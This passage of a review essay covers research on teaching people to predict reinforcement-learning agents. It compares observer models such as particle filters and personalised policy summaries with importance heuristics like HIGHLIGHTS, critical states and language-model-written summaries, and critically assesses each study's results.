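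Lee and colleagues replace exact elimination with a particle filter. This is a large collection of candidate reward weights, called particles, each with a number for how plausible it is that the person believes in those weights. Every demonstration produces inequalities, as before, and every wrong answer produces one more by comparing the person's route with the correct one. Each inequality multiplies a particle's plausibility by

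1 if μ·x ≥ 0

e^(κ μ·x) if μ·x < 0

Here x is the particle's position on the sphere of possible weights, and μ is an arrow of length 1 that points at right angles from the boundary towards the side that fits the demonstration or answer. The setting κ controls how fast plausibility falls on the other side. (I have left out a constant that is the same for every particle.)

The table applies this to the example, with κ at 5 and only mud and steps in the reward.

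| Penalty for mud | Factor from the detour | Factor from the wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If these six candidates started out equally plausible, almost three quarters of the total probability is now on penalties between 1 and 2. Most people with this belief would expect the robot to drive straight through a single patch to save two steps. The two-step detour is therefore worth showing again, although an exact observer could learn nothing more from it.

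The algorithm resets the collection of particles when conflicting evidence pushes their total plausibility below a threshold. It also resamples from time to time, replacing implausible particles with copies of plausible ones, whereas Huang and colleagues reweighted the same fixed candidates throughout. To choose a demonstration, it draws a few beliefs from the filter, as spread out as possible, and computes the route that a person holding each belief would expect. Spreading them out saves computation because people with nearly the same weights usually expect the same route.

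This model and the tolerant observer of Huang and colleagues give different predictions for large maps. Lee's filter measures how far a belief lies from the boundary on the sphere, and a six-step detour round three patches gives the same boundary as a two-step detour round one patch, so the two detours teach the modelled observer equally well. The tolerant observer compares total rewards, so it learns more from the larger map. Neither study tested which prediction is true of people.

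### Tests, feedback and remedial demonstrations

Lee and colleagues divide the teaching into lessons, each about a few related inequalities, such as the limits on the penalty for mud. After the demonstrations in a lesson, the person draws the robot's route on a new map. The algorithm picks a cluttered map that looks unlike the demonstrations, which makes it harder to copy the demonstrated routes.

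If the route is wrong, the person sees the correct one beside their own. They then watch a remedial demonstration, on a simple map, that conveys the inequality they missed, and take another test. If they fail again, they keep taking tests with feedback, without further demonstrations, until they answer correctly. Lee and colleagues base this last step on the testing effect, a finding in education research that taking tests helps people learn. The filter updates after every demonstration and answer.

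Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching. One group saw a fixed sequence of demonstrations selected with the 2022 method. Another also took a test after each lesson and got feedback on mistakes. The third went through the full loop, with remedial demonstrations and tests. All three groups had the same median number of interactions (demonstrations and tests together), 11 in the delivery world and 22 in a harder skateboard world. Everyone then predicted the robot's route on six new maps in each world.

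After exclusions, each group had 68 people. Average regret was 0.42 with the fixed sequence, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full loop. The full loop differed significantly from the fixed sequence (p = 0.027), but the group with tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others.

In the skateboard world, regret fell from 0.62 with the fixed sequence to 0.33 with the full loop. The overall averages imply that it fell from about 0.22 to 0.15 in the delivery world, so the skateboard world accounts for roughly four fifths of the improvement. As in the earlier studies, the larger gain came in the world where people had to plan the most, which also had more room for improvement.

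People did not notice the benefit. The groups did not differ in their ratings of how well they understood the agent (p = 0.41) or how much each demonstration or test had helped. In the skateboard world, people who got tests and feedback without remedial teaching rated the system less usable than people who only watched demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that it may be frustrating to be told you are wrong without getting further instruction.

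### How much the observer model contributed

The design can't show whether the particle filter helped. The group that got tests and feedback but no remedial demonstrations had 0.13 less regret than the fixed-sequence group, out of a total gain of 0.18. The comparisons are too imprecise to divide up the gain confidently, but ordinary practice may well explain most of it, because the final test asked people to draw routes and the fixed-sequence group had not practised this during the lessons.

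The full loop adds several things at once: a demonstration aimed at the mistake, more tests, and a rule that nobody moves on until they get a test right. The filter influences which remedial demonstration the person sees, but the designer could find the missed inequality without it by comparing the wrong route with the right one. A fairer test of the filter would need another group that went through the same loop but saw remedial demonstrations chosen in a simpler way, such as a repeat from the same lesson.

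Lee and colleagues also excluded two people, both from the full loop. One passed every diagnostic test and so never saw any remedial teaching. Excluding this person probably made the full loop look slightly worse. The other repeatedly failed similar tests and had an extreme number of interactions, and this exclusion probably made the full loop look slightly better.

Narayan used the same curriculum to test whether people learn more when they have to give explanations. Her 39 participants all saw the same demonstrations and test maps. One group only drew routes, a second also explained their answers, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and then corrected it. Participants took a final test straight away, and those who returned took a second one 24 to 36 hours later.

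The groups did not differ significantly in either regret or the number of correct routes. The two groups who wrote explanations improved slightly by the later test, while the group who only drew routes got slightly worse. But only 30 people came back, including 8 of the 13 who had explained their answers. Narayan estimates that a similar study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

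Narayan took the wrong routes from the answers that participants in Lee's study had given, using the most common mistake on each test. Where no single route dominated, she looked for routes that the same false belief would produce. In one delivery test, two wrong routes both suggested that people thought a patch of mud was less than twice as bad as a step. This takes less work than simulating what people might expect, but the designer needs a previous group of learners and has to teach the same curriculum.

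Narayan also collected 363 written explanations from 25 people, which are some of the best evidence so far that people infer rewards in these grid worlds. Fifteen of the 25 mostly described features and trade-offs, and only two mostly described copying earlier examples. Two people classified the explanations and agreed on 78% of the 72 that both had read. Participants who mostly described trade-offs generally did best on the final tests.

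These explanations are less likely to be rationalisations than the descriptions Lage and colleagues collected at the end, because people wrote them while learning. But people who had worked out a trade-off would still have found it easier to describe one, so Narayan's results don't show that encouraging people to think about rewards would improve their predictions. There were only two imitators, so the results are also very weak evidence of how well imitation works.

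### Asking people what they believe

The particle filter starts with the same beliefs for everyone and learns about each person only from their test answers. Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), which Qian and colleagues also tested on simulated observers, starts with questions for each person. It models the person's belief as probabilities over a list of candidate policies and tries to raise the probability of the robot's actual policy. PPS does not assume that the robot pursues rewards optimally or that the person infers those rewards.

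Each question shows a situation and asks what the robot will do. PPS picks the question whose answer it expects to reveal most about which policy the person has in mind. It assumes that the person settles on one policy for a whole quiz, usually of four questions, and finds the policy that best explains all their answers. With the setting that Qian and colleagues chose, their update formula simplifies to

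new probability = ⅔ × old probability + ⅓ if the quiz points to this policy

The rescue task has 24 candidate policies, and each starts with a probability of about 4%. If three quizzes in a row point to the same policy, its probability rises to 36%, then 57%, then 72%. This fits the roughly three quizzes PPS needed with simulated observers. The formula always gives the latest quiz a third of the weight, so the estimate can adjust as someone learns, but one careless quiz also changes it a lot.

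PPS then chooses examples one at a time, always taking whichever would raise the probability of the real policy most. It allows for the chance that people misunderstand an example:

belief after an example = p × belief if they understood it + (1 − p) × belief before

Suppose someone gives the real policy a probability of 0.2, and would raise it to 0.6 if they understood the example. With p at 0.5, PPS estimates that their belief rises to 0.4. No single example can then rule out a policy, so PPS also avoids the problem of contradictory answers.

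Because p shrinks the benefit of every example by the same proportion, it does not affect which single example looks best. It affects only later choices, through the updated belief. PPS sets p to the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly so far, which is a doubtful measure of comprehension. A careful person who arrives with a false belief will get most questions wrong, and PPS will then set p low, as if they had trouble understanding examples.

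Qian and colleagues first checked the estimates with 33 people recruited online. Each person read a description of the robot's goals, such as going to the closest door but avoiding door 4, so the researchers knew which policy that person ought to believe in. In the rescue task, PPS identified that policy for 12 people, and for 7 others it picked one that takes the same action in about 96% of situations. In the navigation task, it identified the right policy for only 2 people and a near-identical one for another 12.

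These results are hard to interpret because the descriptions didn't work very well. People's answers matched the description on only about 6 of 12 questions in the navigation task and 9 of 12 in the rescue task. When PPS settled on a policy other than the one described, it may have been wrong about the person, or the person may not have believed the description.

In the main experiment, 30 students attended in person. They first saw six examples of one robot policy and then learned that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. For the new policy, everyone saw three examples, answered two short quizzes and saw three more. PPS used the answers of 15 students to choose their examples. For the other 15, the algorithm chose examples without using the answers or estimating what each person believed.

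The researchers then asked the students to predict what the robot would do in particular situations and to rank its goals by priority. The students with personalised examples did better on both kinds of question. On the ranking questions, they scored 86% against 71% in the navigation task, and 88% against 77% in the rescue task. Qian and colleagues call the ranking improvement significant, but they report no statistical test, and a group of 15 gives only a rough average. The exact percentages are also odd for groups of 15. For example, 76.92% is 10/13, which suggests that the averages may cover 13 people each.

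The comparison isolates personalisation better than Lee's study isolates the particle filter, since both groups answered questions and neither was told the correct answers. But the study does not show that an observer model beats a simpler rule, because neither experiment with people included a group who saw states picked with an importance heuristic. The only baseline was the same kind of selection without personalisation.

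Adapting to individuals should help only if they differ in what they need to see. In simulations with artificial learners, *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) compared teachers that demonstrated a toy with several buttons. For learners who knew nothing about the toy in advance, a teacher that showed everyone every button did no worse than one that knew what each learner believed. An adaptive teacher that had to infer these beliefs taught the same learners badly when demonstrations carried a higher penalty, because it chose a demonstration with a low penalty when they needed to see the whole toy. When the penalty was lower, it taught all learners well, whereas a teacher that ignored their beliefs helped only some.

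### Letting people choose their own examples

Observers can also choose the examples themselves. They know roughly what puzzles them, which a designer would have to infer, but they can ask only about situations they think of. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, tested whether it works better to let both the system and the observer choose examples. Their system, AI Teacher, selects some examples with an observer model and lets people request others by setting up a situation and asking what the robot would do.

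The observer model is again a set of probabilities over candidate policies, 24 to 32 of them depending on the task. AI Teacher tries to maximise the share of situations that the person would predict correctly, averaged over the policies they might believe in. This gives credit for beliefs that are nearly right, which maximising the probability of the true weights does not. PPS later went back to maximising the probability of the real policy alone, so it may use examples to distinguish two policies that differ in only 4% of situations.

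AI Teacher also plans several examples ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. PPS drops the planning and chooses examples greedily because it has to respond quickly.

Qian and Unhelkar recruited 24 people and had each of them learn about a rescue robot, a navigation robot and a recycling robot. Each person learned about one robot from selected examples only, one from requested examples only, and one from a mixture that they controlled. They could see up to 25 steps of each robot's behaviour, and each selected clip used five. Afterwards they predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

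For all three robots, people who used the mixture scored higher than people who saw only selected examples. The gap was especially large for the recycling robot (90% against 68%). But people who requested all their examples did about as well as those who used the mixture, so the selected examples added little that people couldn't find themselves. The overall effect of teaching method on predictions was not significant (p = 0.17). Each average for a single robot also comes from only eight people, because each person used a different method for each robot.

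The comparison with selected examples is not quite fair either. Qian and Unhelkar used the algorithm of Huang and colleagues to choose examples for the people who saw only selected examples, but used AI Teacher to choose those in the mixture. Better selection could therefore explain part of the gap. The format also differed, since people who saw only selected examples watched five continuous clips, while those making requests could look at up to 25 unrelated situations. If people learn more from distinct cases, as imitators would, requests would do better even if people chose them no better than the algorithm did.

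The researchers chose Huang's algorithm for the test with people because it had done best of their three baselines with simulated observers. The other two were random selection and Importance Advising, which ranks states by the same gap in value as Amir and Amir's rule. The researchers therefore tested an importance heuristic only in simulation. A simulated observer who infers policies by Bayes' rule is likely to favour examples chosen for such an observer, so simulations of this kind are a poor way to decide which rules to test with people.

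Participants liked being able to request examples. Of the 24, 92% rated their own requests as important for learning, and three quarters wanted to decide for themselves how to divide the budget. The method did have a significant effect on how people rated the learning experience (p = 0.049). One participant suggested that, without anything interactive to do, it would be easy to sit through the selected examples without paying attention. In the PPS study, by contrast, people could not request examples, and 16 of 30 said they would want to spend three quarters of their time on examples and a quarter on questions.

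Participants understood the recycling robot quickly but struggled more with the navigation robot, even though the recycling robot has about 80,000 possible states and the navigation robot has 400. The navigation robot sometimes drives backwards, and Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people did not expect this.

### When the robot misperceives the world

All these observer models leave out mistakes in the robot's perception. A robot with a sensible policy may still do something strange because its camera has misidentified an object. A follow-up study, *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024), used a real robot arm that sorts blocks by size and colour. The arm prefers tall red blocks, then tall green, small red and small green ones.

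All 24 participants could see selected examples and request their own in a simulation. Half could also see examples on the physical robot, where they could put anything on the table. One participant used a shoe, and another tried a green pack of gum and green markers to see whether the robot would pick up green objects that were not blocks.

Both groups predicted ordinary sorting almost perfectly (97% with the simulation only, 100% with the simulation and the physical robot) after seeing fewer than one in a thousand of the robot's possible states. They did worse on questions about unexpected situations, such as several objects in one place or different room lighting. People who had used the physical robot got 81% of these right, against 75% for the others, a difference of about one question out of 15 that was not significant (p = 0.20). They also spent an average of 13.5 minutes learning,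 compared with 3.4 minutes for the others, so extra time could explain any benefit.

The study does not compare selected and requested examples, because both groups saw both kinds. It does show that people's requests can test things the algorithm can't easily cover. The algorithm chose its examples using 32 hypotheses about which blocks the robot prefers and where it puts them. None of these covered what the robot would do with a shoe, so that test had to come from a person.

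### Teaching several people at once

A designer may have to show the same demonstrations to a group, such as an emergency team of professionals and volunteers who have just received a robot. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues extend the particle filter to this case in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that everyone starts with the same knowledge but some people learn more easily than others.

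Besides a filter for each person, they propose two for the whole team. The common knowledge filter represents what everybody knows and multiplies the factors from all the members' answers. The joint knowledge filter represents what at least one person knows and uses the largest factor from any one member's answers.

In the test with two patches in a row, two of three people might correctly send the robot round while the third sends it straight through. The correct answer implies a penalty of at least 1, and the wrong answer a penalty of at most 1. The factors below again use κ = 5 and treat all penalties as equally plausible beforehand.

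| Penalty for mud | Each correct answer | Wrong answer | Common knowledge | Joint knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |

Neither result describes the group very well. The common filter settles on a penalty of 1, on the boundary between the two answers, though nobody's answer suggests that they believe in that exact value. The answers leave the joint filter unchanged, because every penalty fits at least one person's answer. The demonstrations that people have already seen would shift both filters towards the truth, but a disagreement would still have these effects. Keeping the individual filters and choosing the demonstration that helps most people would avoid both problems but take more computation.

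Jayaraman and colleagues planned an experiment to compare demonstrations aimed at the least knowledgeable person, the most knowledgeable person, common knowledge and joint knowledge, with individual teaching as the baseline. They expected individual teaching to convey the most but to need more demonstrations and tests. They also expected the filters that model the team to reach a set level of knowledge with fewer demonstrations than the filters that model individuals. The paper reports no results from this experiment. The later paper *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) continues the work on groups whose members differ in how well they learn.

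## Observer models compared with importance heuristics and written summaries

It is still unclear whether modelling the observer helps people predict an agent's behaviour better than an importance heuristic, because none of the teaching experiments described so far showed people states picked with a heuristic. The driving study used random scenes and an exact observer as baselines, and Lage and colleagues compared summaries for two kinds of observer. Lee and colleagues compared against their earlier method in 2022 and a fixed sequence in 2024, and Qian and colleagues compared against examples without personalisation.

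In the one comparison, by Qian and Unhelkar, the driving study's algorithm beat a heuristic, but the observers were simulated and reasoned much as that algorithm assumes. There seems to be no published experiment in which some people saw a heuristic's summary of an agent, others saw an observer model's summary of the same agent, and both groups then predicted what the agent would do. The evidence that heuristics help people comes from other tasks.

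### Picking the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The trained agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, ran each agent through 50 games and kept clips of the five most important moments. One baseline showed the first five clips of the agent's play, as if the observer had watched until they ran out of time. The other showed five random clips.

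Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents if they picked the better player. The clips did not show the score. In the first experiment, 40 people made this choice for every pair of agents with every kind of summary. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For someone who would choose correctly 60% of the time after random clips, 2.4 times the odds means 78%. (The paper prints p = 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but its test statistic implies about 0.008.)

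The first clips misled people most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suggest that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game and so looked reckless. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The original algorithm drops the least important clip when it finds a more important state, so its summary may contain five clips of nearly the same situation. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A moderately important state can therefore stay in the summary if nothing else resembles it.

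This time, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents. Participants' odds of choosing correctly were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two versions differed significantly only for the hardest pair, agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Many participants explained their choice for this pair by saying that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost. Everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of each agent, so the result for this pair may depend largely on one clip.

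People chose better after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out.

### Knowing when to take control

In their paper on critical states, Huang and colleagues tested whether people know when to take over from an agent. In the first of two experiments, 72 people supervised an agent playing Pong. The researchers assembled each set of critical states by hand, with at most one fault. One set left out a state that mattered, such as a ball about to arrive from above. Another included a state that didn't matter, and another showed the agent moving the wrong way. A baseline group saw no states and read only that the agent won 95% of its games.

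People who saw the agent move the wrong way trusted it much less than people who saw a faultless set (p < 0.0001). Leaving out an important state, or including an unimportant one, did not significantly change people's ratings. People who saw sets with either of these flaws took control slightly more often, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Nearly half of the people who saw the faultless set still took control in critical moments, even though they had watched the agent handle similar ones correctly.

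The second experiment used two neural networks that steered a car along a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640, failing in a few simple situations that the first handled. Sixty people saw both cars, either in ten critical states per car, in random states, or in a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in several new situations, seven of them critical.

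People who had seen critical states were more likely to take control from the worse car than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not differ significantly in how they treated the two cars. They were also less likely to take control overall. They gave the better car higher trust ratings too, but the difference was not significant.

This is good evidence that critical states helped people tell these two cars apart, but weaker evidence that people learned where the worse car fails. The analysis combines all seven critical situations, and the paper names only two that the better car handles and the worse one doesn't. People who decided that the second car was generally worse, and took control from it everywhere, would also produce this result.

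### Judging an agent and predicting it

To choose the better Pac-Man player, a person may only need to notice that one agent eats ghosts and the other gets caught, not know which way either will turn at a junction. Conversely, someone who knows the delivery robot's reward weights can predict every route it takes, but can't say whether those routes are good without knowing how much mud really harms the packages.

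Deciding when to take control is closer to prediction, because the person has to anticipate the agent's mistake. But in Pong and on the highway, people mostly know the right action, so they only have to judge whether the agent is competent in that kind of situation. Clips of emergency braking could justify trusting a self-driving car, but a passenger would not know which way it would merge.

Amir and colleagues argue that a summary should suit the person's goal, such as choosing between agents or working alongside one. Amir and Amir mention predicting an agent's actions as another way to evaluate summaries, but they did not test it. They also suggest that someone comparing two agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently.

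*I Don't Think So* (2021) develops a method along these lines. It points out that HIGHLIGHTS summaries of two agents may look alike even when one agent is much better, if both act similarly in the most important states. If the summaries show different situations, the person can't see what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

Using an observer model for this purpose would also lead to showing disagreements. An observer who knows that an agent follows one of two policies, but not which, learns nothing from states where the two policies act alike, so a selector that uses the model will choose states where they differ. Its choices differ from those of an importance heuristic because the model includes what the person is trying to find out.

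### Where each should work better

Selecting examples with an IRL model works best when the agent is good at its task and people know its reward features and what each action leads to. The delivery robot and the merging car meet these conditions fairly well.

An observer who assumes an agent is competent can misread a badly trained one. For example, a Pac-Man agent that keeps running into ghosts would seem not to mind being caught. A model of this observer would then choose examples that teach people this preference, when the agent really has a fault. People might predict its behaviour correctly in similar situations, but they would be wrong wherever the agent happened to avoid the ghosts. An observer model that allows for random mistakes helps only a little, because a trained agent's faults tend to occur in the same places each time.

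A heuristic does not depend on the agent's competence or on what people know. HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips while the agent plays, so it adds little computation. The critical-states method worked with a neural network that chose among continuous steering angles. To model an observer who infers that network's rewards, the designer might have to train a new network for every set of reward weights the observer could believe.

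A heuristic that uses the agent's values is affected by any errors in them. If a delivery robot never encountered stairs in training, for example, it might give driving down them about the same value as going round. The gap between the values of its best and worst actions at the top of the stairs would be close to zero, so a heuristic based on that gap would leave the stairs out of the summary. The person would see only sensible clips and would not learn that the robot may fall.

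Amir and Amir recognise this problem and suggest combining the importance values of several agents. The problem may already have affected their results, since people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the baselines only in summaries of the strongest agent. One explanation Amir and Amir offer is that the weaker agents' values were less accurate. Huang and colleagues expect people to notice when a summary leaves out a state that should be there. But people in the Pong experiment barely reacted to such an omission, even in a simple game where each set contained only one or two correct states. People seem even less likely to notice missing stairs in a building they don't know.

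An observer model could catch this fault if it starts from what people already believe. Most people would expect a robot to avoid stairs, so an algorithm that looks for wrong predictions would find one there and show people what the robot does. A model that starts with no expectations could miss the fault, because an imitator that had seen the robot drive straight ahead everywhere else might correctly predict that it would drive straight down the stairs. The algorithm would then not select that behaviour.

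Heuristics also depend on how the designer defines importance. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the definition varies between environments, depending on the actions available. If the delivery robot could drop its package at any moment and lose a large reward, dropping it would be the worst action in almost every state. The gap between the best and worst actions would then be large almost everywhere and would reveal little about mud. Comparing the best action with the average one, as Huang and colleagues do, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

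Huang and colleagues' other definition of a critical state, based on how few actions the policy is likely to take, needs an agent that acts randomly when its choice makes little difference. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. They therefore trained their networks with a method that rewards randomness, but still found the definition based on values more reliable.

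Repetition is easier to fix. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does it by comparing states, and Huang and colleagues do it by sorting the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and showing the most critical state from each. A diversity rule assumes that someone who has seen one state can guess what the agent does in similar ones. This makes it a simple version of the imitating observer, although Lage and colleagues treat diversity as a heuristic, in contrast to methods that model how people generalise. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped on the hardest pair of agents, which fits the driving study's finding that people did best when their scenes covered every strategy.

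### Combining importance with an observer model

An importance heuristic estimates how much a mistake would matter in a given state, and an observer model estimates how likely the person is to make one. Multiplying the two gives the expected regret of the person's prediction in that state.

Suppose an observer has seen the delivery robot make its two-step detour and knows that each step loses 1. They think the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and the true penalty is 3. The table compares three maps the designer could show next, treating each route as a single action. (As before, a penalty under which the robot would be indifferent counts as half a wrong prediction.)

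| Map | Robot's route | Reward gap between routes | Chance of a wrong prediction | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three patches in a row, two-step detour | Round | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| One patch, four-step detour | Through | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Three patches in a row, twelve-step detour | Through | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |

The heuristic would choose the first map, where the observer already knows what the robot will do. A model of an exact observer would rate the second and third maps equally, since both show that the penalty is at most 4. Selecting by expected regret would pick the third map, where a wrong guess loses three times as much reward.

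This rule finds the map where the person's misunderstanding is most serious, but that map may not teach them the most about other maps. A fuller version would calculate how much regret each possible demonstration would leave across all the robot's journeys, giving more weight to common ones. It would then show the demonstration that leaves the least. Amir and Amir similarly say that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't read too much into one event.

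The combination would still miss the stairs if it took the reward gap from the robot's own values, because that gap is zero and multiplying it by any probability gives zero. The designer would have to estimate how bad a fall would be without relying on the robot's values.

Huang and colleagues propose a different combination when discussing their critical-states results. People who see only critical states have to guess which other states the agent considers critical. The researchers suggest, but did not test, modelling how people make that guess and then showing further states, critical or not, to correct it.

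### Summaries written by a language model

A designer can also describe the agent's behaviour in words. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which uses a large language model to write the description. A program turns each step of the agent's behaviour into text, covering what the agent could see, what it did and the reward so far. The language model reads the text of many episodes and writes several draft summaries. If the text is too long to read at once, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries. The system represents each draft as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and averages these lists. It then picks the draft whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range, to avoid a summary that is too generic or too unusual.

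Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning checked SySLLM's summaries. Each watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote their own description of it. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the points the students made, counting a partial match as half. The students also agreed with about 84% of SySLLM's points. They may have been lenient, because they were judging ready-made statements about an agent they had watched for only two minutes. All of them rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in the squares beside it.

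The researchers then compared SySLLM's summaries with those of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study of 192 people. It used three agents in a small grid world, where the task is to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see a 7 × 7 area, another only a 3 × 3 area, and the third acted at random. Participants watched a two-minute video of one agent, rated both summaries of it, and said which better reflected its behaviour. Of the participants, 75.5% chose SySLLM's summary, which also received higher ratings on all eight measures of quality, such as clarity.

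The baseline, which the paper's abstract describes as state-of-the-art demonstration-based explanations, is an importance heuristic from 2018, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer text to demonstrations chosen with an observer model. The procedure may also have favoured text, because people had just watched two minutes of the agent. The clips showed them more of its behaviour, while the text offered an interpretation.

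A second task measured understanding. Participants saw either the text or the clips, then picked out the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. People who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent. Participants didn't have to predict what an agent would do in a new situation in either task, so the study doesn't show whether text improves prediction.

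The studies covered here offer only indirect evidence on that question, and it is not encouraging, since the written descriptions that Qian and colleagues gave people did not work very well. For the navigation robot, the description gave the goal but not the robot's habits, such as driving forward before turning whenever it had to do both. The people who read it saw no demonstrations of that robot, and a longer description might have worked better.

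In principle, text could convey exactly what demonstrations convey only roughly. The detour and the crossing show that the delivery robot's penalty for mud is between two and four steps, whereas a single sentence could state that the robot will accept up to three extra steps to avoid each patch. The published SySLLM summaries are mostly less precise than this. According to one, an agent turns towards the nearest key or door, and according to another, an agent opens the red door before the blue one. These facts are useful, but readers can't tell from them how much of one thing the agent would give up for another. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries, and OpenAI had replaced it several times by the time the paper appeared, so newer models might do better.

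People who watch demonstrations generalise from the agent's behaviour themselves, whereas people who read SySLLM's written summaries get a language model's generalisation. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model had seen only a description of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so it inferred this explanation from behaviour, as an observer would. If the inference is wrong, the reader cannot tell from the text.

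In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) makes a similar point about her own system, warning that fluent explanations may give a false sense of understanding and that more abstract explanations are harder to check against what the agent does.

Prediction tests would help detect false summaries, which should lead people to wrong predictions even if people like them. Studies of other formats already use questions with right answers. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks, and did better with a new kind of summary than with a separate graph of each agent's behaviour.

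Admoni and colleagues propose combining text with visual examples in future work. If each written claim came with clips of the agent, people could check some of the claims themselves. The designer would have to choose the clips carefully, because a clip that fits a claim may fit several false ones equally well. The robot's two-step detour would be a poor choice for the claim about three extra steps, because a robot that accepted ten extra steps would take it too. A better choice would be a pair of clips with the same three patches of mud in a row, where the robot takes an eight-step detour in one and refuses a ten-step detour in the other.
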